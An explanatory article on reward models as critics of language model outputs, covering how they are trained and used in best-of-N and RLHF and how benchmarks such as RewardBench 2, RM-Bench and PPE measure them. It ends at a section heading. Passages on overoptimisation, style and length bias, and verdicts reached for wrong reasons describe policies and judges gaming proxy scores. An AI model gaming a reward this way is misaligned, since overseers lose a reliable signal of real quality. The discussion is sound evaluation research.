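# Reward models as critics of language model outputs: how they are benchmarked, and whether stronger ones give better critiques

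## What reward models and critiques are, and how they are used

A reward model is a learned model that judges the quality of a language model's output. It takes a prompt and one or more candidate answers, and returns a score or a choice between the answers. Developers rely on reward models because much of what people want from a language model (tact, clarity, sense about when to refuse) is hard to write down as a rule, while most people can say which of two answers they prefer. A model fitted to many such comparisons can stand in for the people who made them and judge far more outputs than they could read. Many newer reward models also write a critique, an account of what is right or wrong with an output, before giving a verdict (the final score or choice). The way developers train these models does not ensure that the critique explains the verdict, or that a model with more accurate verdicts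 gives better reasons.

A reward model judges the outputs of the policy, which is the language model that developers are training or sampling from. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In that field, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in a given situation. For language models, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. The policy usually receives one reward per answer.

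### From preference pairs to scores

Most reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected" by a person or, increasingly, by another language model. Labellers can also compare more than two answers at once. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of this method to language models, they picked the best of four. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

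To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves for rating sports teams. It gives each item a hidden strength and treats each observed choice as a noisy reflection of the two strengths. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

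Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 1. The strengths are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x),$$

which here is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. Had the labeller preferred the other answer, the same two scores would have produced a loss of 1.31, and the training step would have pushed the scores much harder. A gap of 3 in the right direction brings the probability to 0.95 and the loss down to 0.05, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute little further.

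The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and training on pairs does not guarantee that a 2 on one prompt means the same as a 2 on another. Developers set the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team, for example, shifted its scores so that answers written by its own labellers averaged zero.

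A reward model is normally a language model in which developers have replaced the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with one that outputs a single number at each token. The standard method uses only the number at the last token of the answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this method and proposes changing it.

### Best-of-N and RLHF

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the policy. A developer draws N answers to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Only which answer ranks first affects the choice, so the gaps between scores do not matter. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applies the procedure to summaries and describes it as a mildly optimised policy that requires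 no training. However, the model must generate N answers for every reply.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy's own weights. It starts from a language model that developers have already trained on examples of good answers, and keeps a frozen copy as a reference. The policy then generates answers to a set of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The loop repeats many times. What it tries to maximise is

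$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. The outer average runs over the training prompts. The inner average is the expected reward for a prompt, which weights the score of each answer by how likely the policy is to give it. The formula subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this movement by averaging the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. For example, an answer that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference has a log ratio of 0.69. If the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the answer needs about 0.07 more reward to offset the penalty. A larger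 $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, which the reward model supplies, from an unknown ground-truth reward that encodes what people want. RLHF raises the proxy directly, in the hope that the ground truth will rise too. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Optimising too far without the penalty is likely to cause overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has levelled off or begun to fall.

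Best-of-N also moves away from the original policy, but by a limited amount. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives its KL divergence as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. Each doubling of N adds at most about 0.7, whereas an RLHF run with a weak KL penalty can keep drifting for as long as training continues.

Because of that drift, the source of the judged outputs matters. During RLHF, the reward model scores on-policy outputs, which are sampled from the policy being trained. The pairs used to train and test the reward model are often off-policy, meaning that other models or earlier versions of the policy wrote them. A reward model may rank these pairs well and still misjudge the kinds of outputs the policy has since learned to write.

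Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Reward models also have uses outside these methods, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists filtering training data as one.

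### Scalar and generative reward models

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which output a number without explaining it. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its assessment in ordinary text and ends with a verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also lists semi-scalar models, which have one output for a score and another for a critique. Some sources use "generative" more broadly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes some models that only output the probability of a word such as "good". Below, the term "generative reward model" refers only to models that write a critique.

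Any capable language model can judge answers if prompted to, a method widely known as "LLM-as-a-judge". In one widely copied prompt, which Lambert reproduces, the model receives the user's question and two answers labelled A and B. It must act as an impartial judge, compare the answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore their order and length. It must then give a brief explanation and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. Other developers train a model specifically for judging.

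*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a judgement. The prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists an economic crisis, social inequality under the old regime, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American war. Answer B attributes the revolution mainly to Louis XVI, whom it describes as a weak leader unable to control the country, and to popular anger at the monarchy. The generative reward model first writes a critique, which says that both answers are factually correct but that A is better structured and lists several interconnected causes. It then gives its verdict, A. The human label is also A, but the human critique gives a different reason, that B is historically inaccurate in blaming the king's weakness above all. The model therefore reaches the right verdict,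 but its critique misses the main fault in B and calls B factually correct.

A verdict of this sort compares two answers, but an RLHF run needs a number for each answer it trains on. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes one way to get a number, which is to take the natural log of the probability the model gave the verdict letter. If the model gave "A" a probability of 0.9, the reward for preferring A is ln 0.9, or −0.11, compared with −2.3 for a letter with a probability of 0.1. Developers can also use pointwise scoring, in which the model assesses one answer at a time and writes out a grade. In either case, ordinary RLHF passes only the number to the policy, unless someone adds a step that uses the text of the critique.

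A language model generates text one token at a time, with each token conditioned on everything before it, so a critique can affect the verdict only if it comes first. Even then, the verdict may not depend on the critique. The model still has the question and both answers in its input, and features of the answers that the critique never mentions, such as their length, can determine the choice. A fluent critique is therefore weak evidence about what produced the verdict.

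### Outcome-only training and the two-way choice

The usual way to train a generative reward model makes this looseness worse. Preference datasets mostly record which answer won and seldom why, so developers reward the model for the one thing they can check. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) states the rule in its plainest form: the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. This is outcome-only training. (The similar term "outcome reward model" usually means something else, a model that predicts whether a worked solution will end in the correct answer.)

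In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the model writes several judgements of the same pair. Each receives its 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If six of eight judgements reach the right verdict, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct judgement gets an adjustment of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The algorithm applies that adjustment to every token in the judgement, including the critique. All six correct judgements therefore become more probable by the same rule, whether the critique identified the real flaw, raised a trivial point or contained a false statement about the text. If all eight verdicts are right, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair, however much the critiques differ.

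*Judging the Justification* (2026) explains that the outcome reward constrains how often the model reaches the correct verdict, but not which reasons it gives when it does. Two judges with equal success rates earn equal rewards even if only one reasons soundly.

Training on final answers alone is also common in mathematics, but it is less of a worry there because most problems have many possible wrong answers. If a model correctly answers 4,181, it has probably done something right on the way. A pairwise judgement has only two possible answers, so random guessing is right half the time. If a judge identifies the decisive flaw in half of all pairs and guesses at random on the rest, it will be right on 75% of all pairs, and a third of those correct verdicts will be luck. With four answers to choose from, the same judge would be right 62.5% of the time, and a fifth of its correct verdicts would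 be luck. Guesses can also be systematic. If the labellers tended to like longer answers, a model that always picks the longer one will beat chance without assessing anything else, and outcome-only training will reinforce the habit.

Developers of mathematical training sets face this problem with multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which they drop or rewrite so that the model must supply the answer. Wang and colleagues observe that this remedy isn't available for pairwise judging, because comparing two answers is the task itself. In practice, judges do sometimes reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons. How often this happens has to be measured, since the arithmetic above shows only that a judge with a respectable success rate could still reach many of its correct verdicts this way.

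### Three senses of "critic"

The word "critic" has several meanings in this literature. It can mean anything that scores a finished output, which makes every reward model a critic. It can also mean a model that writes critiques. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses this second meaning. Its critic writes feedback on a first draft, and a separate model, the actor, revises the draft in response. A generative reward model both scores outputs and writes critiques, so one can ask whether it does the two equally well.

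From here on, "critic" refers to a model that assesses finished outputs or writes critiques of them. In reinforcement learning proper, the word means a value estimator. Actor-critic algorithms pair a policy, the actor, with a second model that predicts how much reward is still to come from a given point. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the actor-critic algorithm behind the early RLHF systems, the critic estimates from a half-finished answer the reward the finished one will get, and PPO then strengthens the choices that turned out better than the estimate. The value estimator learns from the current policy's own outputs, so its targets change as the policy changes, while an ordinary reward model learns from a fixed set of preference labels. The two are easy to confuse, partly because developers sometimes make one out of the other, as with InstructGPT, whose value estimator began as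 a copy of its reward model.

### Verdicts, reasons and effects

Whether a better reward model is a better critic involves at least three questions. One is whether the model chooses correctly. Researchers measure this with label accuracy, the share of test items on which the model's verdict matches the label, which applies to both scalar and generative models.

When a model gives reasons for its judgement, they have to be checked separately from its choice of answer. This requires an independent account of what is wrong with the answer, such as the human critique in the French Revolution case, and a way to decide whether two differently worded accounts make the same point. Label accuracy does not firmly limit how good or bad the reasons can be, because a model can pick the right answer for a wrong reason, or describe both answers' faults accurately but weigh them differently from the labeller.

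Reward models can also be tested by whether using them improves behaviour. For scores, this means comparing the policy's answers with and without best-of-N or RLHF. For critiques, it means giving them to a person or model who can act on them. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* defines separate rewards for a critique's quality and its effect. The critique-quality reward grades the critique alone on six criteria, including whether it is specific, actionable and faithful. The outcome-gain reward ignores the critique and compares the revised answer with the draft, giving 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if it is about equal and 0 if it is worse. A well-argued critique can score highly on the six criteria without improving the answer, if the reviser can't carry out the advice. An answer can also improve after a mistaken critique, if it only needed a second attempt.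 The reward model that guided the improvement should not also judge it, because a policy trained to raise a score tends to raise it whether or not the answers get better.

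## How benchmarks score reward models

The usual way to measure a reward model is with a labelled preference benchmark, a fixed set of items that each contain a prompt, two or more answers and a label marking the best one. The main result is label accuracy, the share of items on which the model agrees with the label. A scalar model agrees if it gives the labelled answer the highest score, and a generative model agrees if it names that answer or gives it the best grade.

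A reward model's score depends on choices the benchmark's designers make before they test any model, and two benchmarks that both report "accuracy" can differ in all of them. Designers can take prompts from real conversations, write their own, or copy them from existing tests. The bad answers may come from a weaker model, from a strong model that made a mistake on its own, or from a model told to insert an error. The labels can come from human votes, another language model, or an automatic check, such as running a program to see if it works. Designers also choose how many answers to compare for each prompt and how to combine the results from different domains into one number.

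### From RewardBench to JudgeBench

The Allen Institute for AI released *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in 2024. It pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer, in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The rejected answer usually has a flaw that a reader could verify, such as a bug or a false statement. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, count 2,985 prompts, many from older tests of chatbots. Three of the first five leaders were language models trained with DPO, which can serve as reward models because their probabilities imply a score for each answer.

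RewardBench is now of little use for measuring progress. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes results on it as nearly saturated and says the benchmark's design favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Researchers still report RewardBench results, as in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026).

Many early benchmark pairs matched a strong model's answer with a weak model's. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in *RM-Bench* that a reward model can get such pairs right by recognising the strong model's style. They therefore had one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, write both answers for most of their prompts. For factual questions, they got it to insert an error into its own good answer, and human annotators confirmed the error. For code and mathematics, they sampled solutions until they had one right and one wrong.

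One example concerns Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

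To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues produced every answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. They paired each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average over the three in which the correct answer is longer or more formatted, and hard accuracy is the average over the three in which the wrong answer is.

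Random guessing would score 50% on all of them. Leading models of 2024 scored only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, so their bias toward long, formatted text outweighed their ability to judge content. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model of that generation, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored 88.9% on easy comparisons, 71.9% on normal ones and 42.1% on hard ones. A smaller model that the same developer released in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5%. Style still lowers its accuracy by about ten points between the easy and hard comparisons, but no longer decides most of the hard ones.

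RMB, also from 2024, covers a wider range of situations, with 25,845 instances in 49 scenarios according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). *CDRRM* (2026) describes it as a test of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Malik and colleagues report that a language model judge determines the preferences. A high score on RMB therefore shows agreement with that judge, but not necessarily with people.

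Frick and colleagues designed Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to avoid model judges and planted errors. The benchmark has two halves with different kinds of label. The human half consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 models and more than 121 languages. PPE measures the reward model's accuracy on single votes, excluding ties, and whether it ranks the 20 models in the same order as the voters do. A reward model can do well on the ranking while getting many single votes wrong, because individual errors partly cancel out.

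The other half of PPE tests correctness. Frick and colleagues took questions from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. For each question, they sampled 32 answers from one model, so the reward model can't use the writer's identity as a clue. An automatic check marked each answer right or wrong. They dropped questions on which nearly all or nearly none of the answers were right, leaving 2,555 questions and 81,760 answers.

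This half also allows a direct simulation of best-of-N. For every K from 1 to 32, the scorer draws K of the 32 answers, takes the one the reward model rates highest, and checks whether it is correct. With a good reward model, accuracy rises with K because a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct answer. But a larger sample is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. On coding questions, many of the accuracy curves rose and then fell as K increased, which is overoptimisation on a small scale.

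JudgeBench (2024) pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* puts the accuracy of GPT-4o and the best reward models on it at about 64%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Jia and colleagues have since reported 93.3% for a system built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Rejected answers | Basis of the label | Answers compared |
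|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly older tests | Other models' answers, planted faults | Existing labels and hand checks | 2 |
| RM-Bench | Older tests | Mostly the same model as the chosen answer | Human checks, unit tests, known answers | 2, in nine style pairings |
| RMB | Real conversations | Various models | A model judge | 2 or more |
| PPE, human half | Chatbot Arena | 20 models | One visitor's vote | 2 |
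| PPE, correctness half | Five older tests | The same model as the correct answer | Automatic check | Up to 32 |
| JudgeBench | Hard questions with known answers | Incorrect solutions | Correctness | 2 |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unpublished user questions | 20 models, some told to err | Differs by domain | 4 |

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first RewardBench, published its successor in 2025. ICLR 2026 lists it as *RewardEval*. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are questions that real users asked chatbots and that no earlier dataset had published. The team also made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common tests of language models. Each item outside the Ties domain has one right answer and three wrong ones, so picking at random scores 25%.

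| Domain | Items | What is wrong with the rejected answers | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | OpenRS with Qwen3-235B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often deep in the text | 84.6 | 97.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break an explicit constraint | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong result | 77.6 | 92.0 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should refuse | 96.7 | 95.6 |
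| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 | 86.8 |
| Ties | 102 | Not among the several valid answers | 81.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 90.7 |

The labeling procedure differs by domain. For Factuality, GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. For mathematics, the team took the most common result among many sampled solutions as correct, then checked every item by hand.

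The instruction-following items attach a constraint to an ordinary question, such as avoiding the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji, and a program checks whether each answer meets it. It can be hard to say whether a poor answer that meets the constraint is better than an excellent one that doesn't. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by taking all four answers to a prompt from one model, so that their general quality is similar, and by dropping constraints that spoiled the answers.

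Ties needs its own rule because its prompts have several right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow," for example, has seven. A reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer and give them similar scores. The Ties score combines a test of whether every right answer outscores every wrong one with a test of whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

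Suppose a reward model scores the right answers "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6 and "violet" 4.1, and the wrong answer "brown" 3.8. Every right answer scores above "brown", so the model passes the test of order, but it fails the test of margins because the gap between "violet" and "brown" is only 0.3, smaller than the 0.9 spread from "red" to "violet". If "brown" had scored 2.0, the gap would have been 2.1 and the model would have passed both tests. The margin matters in RLHF because the policy learns from the size of the scores. With the original scores, switching from "violet" to "red" would increase the policy's reward more than switching from "brown" to "violet".

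The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each of the 160 instruction-following items has about three times the weight of each of the 495 Focus items. The average can also hide large differences between domains. In Jia and colleagues' results, the same method scores 85.7 with gpt-oss-120b as its judge and 85.8 with DeepSeek-V3.2. The gpt-oss version scores 94.8 on Safety and 77.7 on Focus, while the DeepSeek version scores 81.2 and 92.6. For a developer who mainly needs a judge of refusals, the difference in Safety scores matters more than the similar averages.

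### The leaders, and what their scores measure

In the 2025 results from Malik and colleagues, the best overall score was 84.1, from the Skywork model in the table. The weakest domain by far was precise instruction following, where most of the 21 top models they list scored below 50, including Claude Opus 4 at 41.9. Mathematics was the next weakest, though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.8 there.

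In February 2026 Jia and colleagues reported a score of 90.7 on RewardBench 2 with OpenRS (Open Rubric System), which uses a general language model as a judge without extra training. The judge lists the differences between two answers, writes criteria for those differences and compares the answers on each criterion. Ordinary code then adds up the results. The judge chooses criteria by following a written guide, which the team improved by automated trial and error on separate preference data. The comparison in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) includes no higher score on RewardBench 2. Instruction following is still the weakest domain, at 73.5.

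These newer scores depend on the whole set-up, not only on the model. With the same judge, OpenRS drops from 90.7 to 86.1 if it scores answers one at a time instead of comparing them, and to 85.4 if it uses the first draft of the guide. Chen and colleagues ran OpenRS with a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-27B, and got 84.0. With its weights unchanged, the same model scores 81.1 with an ordinary judging prompt and 77.7 when that prompt includes a bank of general evaluation materials. It reaches 85.0 with Chen and colleagues' own method, Skill-RM, which lets it look up such materials when it needs them, and 86.0 when Skill-RM uses evidence specific to each item, such as constraints to check or the output of a verifying program.

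Prompts had a similar effect on the correctness half of PPE, where Claude 3.5 averaged 68% with one widely used judging prompt and 59% with another. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) describe a benchmark score as depending on the model, the software around it, the effort spent on getting good answers and several other factors, most of which leaderboards leave out.

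Differences in averaging can also distort a comparison. Jia and colleagues compare their JudgeBench score of 93.3 with 82.0 for RationaleRM, the strongest earlier system. Their score is the plain mean of four category scores. They also list RationaleRM's category scores (73.4, 89.8, 82.1 and 95.2), which have a plain mean of 85.1, so the 82.0 must come from some other weighting. With plain means for both, the lead is about 8 points rather than 11.

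Small differences in score may be due to chance. At 50% accuracy on 160 items, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 4 points. For a model that scores in the mid-eighties on all of RewardBench 2, it is roughly 1 point. Comparisons between two models tested on the same items are somewhat more precise, but the one-point difference between Skill-RM and OpenRS with the smaller judge is still weak evidence that either is better.

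### Two answers or four

According to Malik and colleagues, leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Harder items account for some of the drop, but some of it is arithmetic. Suppose a reward model ranks the right answer above any given wrong answer 90% of the time. On a benchmark of pairs it scores 90%. With three wrong answers it has to win three comparisons, and if these were independent its chance of winning them all would be

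$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729,$$

or about 73%. The same model with the same ability has lost 17 points because of the format.

In practice the comparisons are not independent, because all three include the right answer. A scalar model gives that answer a single score, so if the score is too low, the answer may lose several comparisons at once. A model that scores four answers at random ranks the right one first 25% of the time, whereas three independent coin flips all come out right 12.5% of the time. Prompts also vary in difficulty. A model that lacks information about cricket may misjudge every answer to a cricket question, but it gets all three comparisons right on an easy prompt. The wrong answers to a prompt may also share a fault that the model fails to detect.

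A model with 90% accuracy on pairs can score anywhere from 70% to 90% on the one-in-four format, depending on how its losses are spread across items. It scores 70% if it never loses more than one of an item's three comparisons, and 90% if it always loses all three together. If every right answer is better than every wrong one by the same true margin, and each answer's score has an independent, normally distributed error, 90% on pairs corresponds to about 78%.

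Published results match this pattern loosely, since the two benchmarks use different prompts. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters scores 76.9% on RewardBench and 54.4% on five of the six domains of RewardBench 2, compared with the 45% predicted by cubing 0.769.

Having to judge four answers also causes a practical problem for generative models. Malik and colleagues tried both asking the models to pick the best of all four answers at once and asking them to grade each answer separately from 1 to 10. When grading separately, the models often gave several answers the same grade. A two-way tie for first place earned half a point and a four-way tie earned a quarter, which is what guessing would earn. The published figure for each generative model is the better of its two results, a choice that scalar models did not need.

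The order of the answers can also affect a pairwise test, because some judges favour whichever comes first. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the order at random. Jia and colleagues run every comparison in both orders and accept a preference only if the two runs agree. A judge that always picks the first answer would be right half the time under shuffling, but would never register a preference under this stricter rule.

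### What can distort a score

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Reward models are especially exposed because they are built from language models trained on much of the public internet. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models with only the initial training on text) on 20 benchmarks. When prompted with a few test items, some models reproduced others in full, including questions, options and answers that were not in the prompt. The paper proposes recomputing scores with every leaked item marked wrong. If a model gets 850 of 1,000 items right, and 95 of those were leaked, its adjusted score is 75.5% instead of 85%. This correction is harsh because the model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway.

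Reused prompts are a related risk. RM-Bench and the correctness half of PPE both take their mathematics problems from a test called MATH. Malik and colleagues point out that if a benchmark shares prompts with the tests that later measure the trained policy, a correlation between the two may partly reflect the overlap. Their own prompts were new in 2025, but they are no longer new to models trained after their publication. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* makes the same point about altered versions of RewardBench items, which are new only until they enter the training data.

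Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and conclude that keeping the test set private prevents only the direct kind. Another kind arises during the evaluation itself, for instance if a judge with web access can look up the answers. Chatbot Arena constantly produces new votes, so the half of PPE based on human votes can be renewed, but scores from before and after the renewal can't be compared.

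A milder problem arises when developers tune their models to a benchmark without training on its items. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two RewardBench versions agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own. They read this as a possible sign that outside developers had optimised for the older version.

Label errors limit measured accuracy. If 10% of the labels on two-answer items are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%. A judge that is right 95% of the time scores about 86%, because it is marked wrong on most of the mislabelled items and gets credit only for the few where its own mistake matches the label. Human votes are particularly noisy, partly because people disagree about what makes an answer good. For this reason, Malik and colleagues left some contested topics out of the Safety domain, such as how far a model should present itself as human.

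Cleaning the labels can introduce bias. Jia and colleagues used only the Chinese part of PPE's human votes, about 1,200 items, and marked obvious label errors after consulting several strong model judges and human reviewers. If strong judges help decide which human votes are mistakes, the remaining votes will tend to agree with strong judges. The Factuality domain of RewardBench 2 has a similar weakness. It excludes items on which GPT-4o and Claude disagreed, which probably included many of the hardest. An item with an error that both models missed would still be in the benchmark with the wrong label.

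Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, which is why Frick and colleagues objected to them. An experiment by Malik and colleagues supports the objection. Reward models scored lower on Factuality items when the items were built only from mistakes that models had made without being told to. Malik and colleagues still used both kinds of error, because natural errors alone would have yielded fewer items.

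Favoring longer answers can raise or lower a reward model's benchmark score. PPE includes a baseline that always picks the longer answer. It averages 46% on the correctness half, slightly worse than guessing, but only 31% on coding questions. Always choosing the shorter program would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, better than all but one of the 15 reward models and judges compared. So a good score on those coding questions doesn't prove that a model can tell working code from broken code.

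Reward models also tend to give higher scores to text from the language model they were built from. Malik and colleagues used reward models built from Llama, Qwen and Tulu models to score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. They compared ranks because scores from different reward models are not on a common scale. Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own family higher than the other groups did. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it remained when they separated the models by training data. If one company's model wrote most of the correct answers in a benchmark, reward models built from it would have an advantage. Drawing answers from 20 different models reduces this risk.

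Scores can also change with the wording. reWordBench (2025) alters RewardBench items in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding typing errors. The drop in accuracy measures how much a model depends on surface form. Malik and colleagues cite its results as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle. *Reward Auditor* applies a similar approach to several benchmarks and finds that making the text longer or more structured affects reward models more on RewardBench's chat items than on RM-Bench's. A model's apparent robustness therefore depends partly on which items the tester alters.

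High correlations between benchmarks are only limited evidence that they would agree on the order of the top five reward models. Across 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between RewardBench 2 and each of RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two halves of PPE. But they had deliberately trained three of the 17 on reversed preferences, and one of these scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2. Almost any test would separate such poor models from competent ones, so including them raises the correlations.

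### Finding the faulty step, and judging for one person

Some benchmarks test whether a model can find errors within an answer, rather than only choose between finished answers. ProcessBench (2024) consists of 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems, many at competition level. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. The model has to find that step or declare the solution correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't score well by always reporting an error or never reporting one. A model that is right on 60% of the flawed solutions and 90% of the correct ones scores 72%, compared with an ordinary average of 75%.

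Guessing is much less likely to succeed when a model must find the first wrong step in a solution than when it must choose between two answers. A ten-step solution allows eleven responses, one for each step and one for no error. This format also comes closer to testing a critique, because the model must identify where the error is. However, a model can pick the right step for the wrong reason, and the method only suits work that divides into steps with a clear point of failure, which would be hard to find in a tactless letter, for example.

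Other designers have questioned the idea of a single right answer. Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the particular user wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen answer that followed the list and a rejected answer under instructions to avoid what the user wanted. Five annotators then graded every answer from 1 to 5. The chosen answers averaged at least 4.84 in every subject area for meeting the user's wishes, and the rejected ones averaged at most 1.49.

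The highest accuracy that Ma and colleagues report in any area is 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash. That model also wrote both answers, so a bias toward its own writing would not explain the result. The figure is hard to interpret because the reward models did not see the user's history in the main test, as most are not built to take it as input. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to an overlap between personal preferences and what most people like. General quality may also have helped, because the rejected answers scored about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than the chosen ones on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A model could therefore do fairly well without any information about the user.

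### What label accuracy leaves out

Every benchmark described here except ProcessBench records only which answer the reward model preferred or what score it gave. Critiques don't affect the result, so the judgement about the French Revolution would count as fully correct. If developers train a model only on outcomes and then test it on label accuracy, nobody has checked its reasons at either stage.

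The answers in a benchmark are also fixed, so they are mostly off-policy for any model that developers later train. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used answers from 20 existing models. PPE's 32 samples per question are closer to what a reward model scores during RLHF. Frick and colleagues chose that number partly because picking the best of 32 shifts the outputs about as far from the original model as RLHF typically does. But those samples come from four models that nobody was training against the reward model being tested, so only a training run can show how it scores a policy that has adapted to it.

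## Theory and simulation: when higher accuracy helps training

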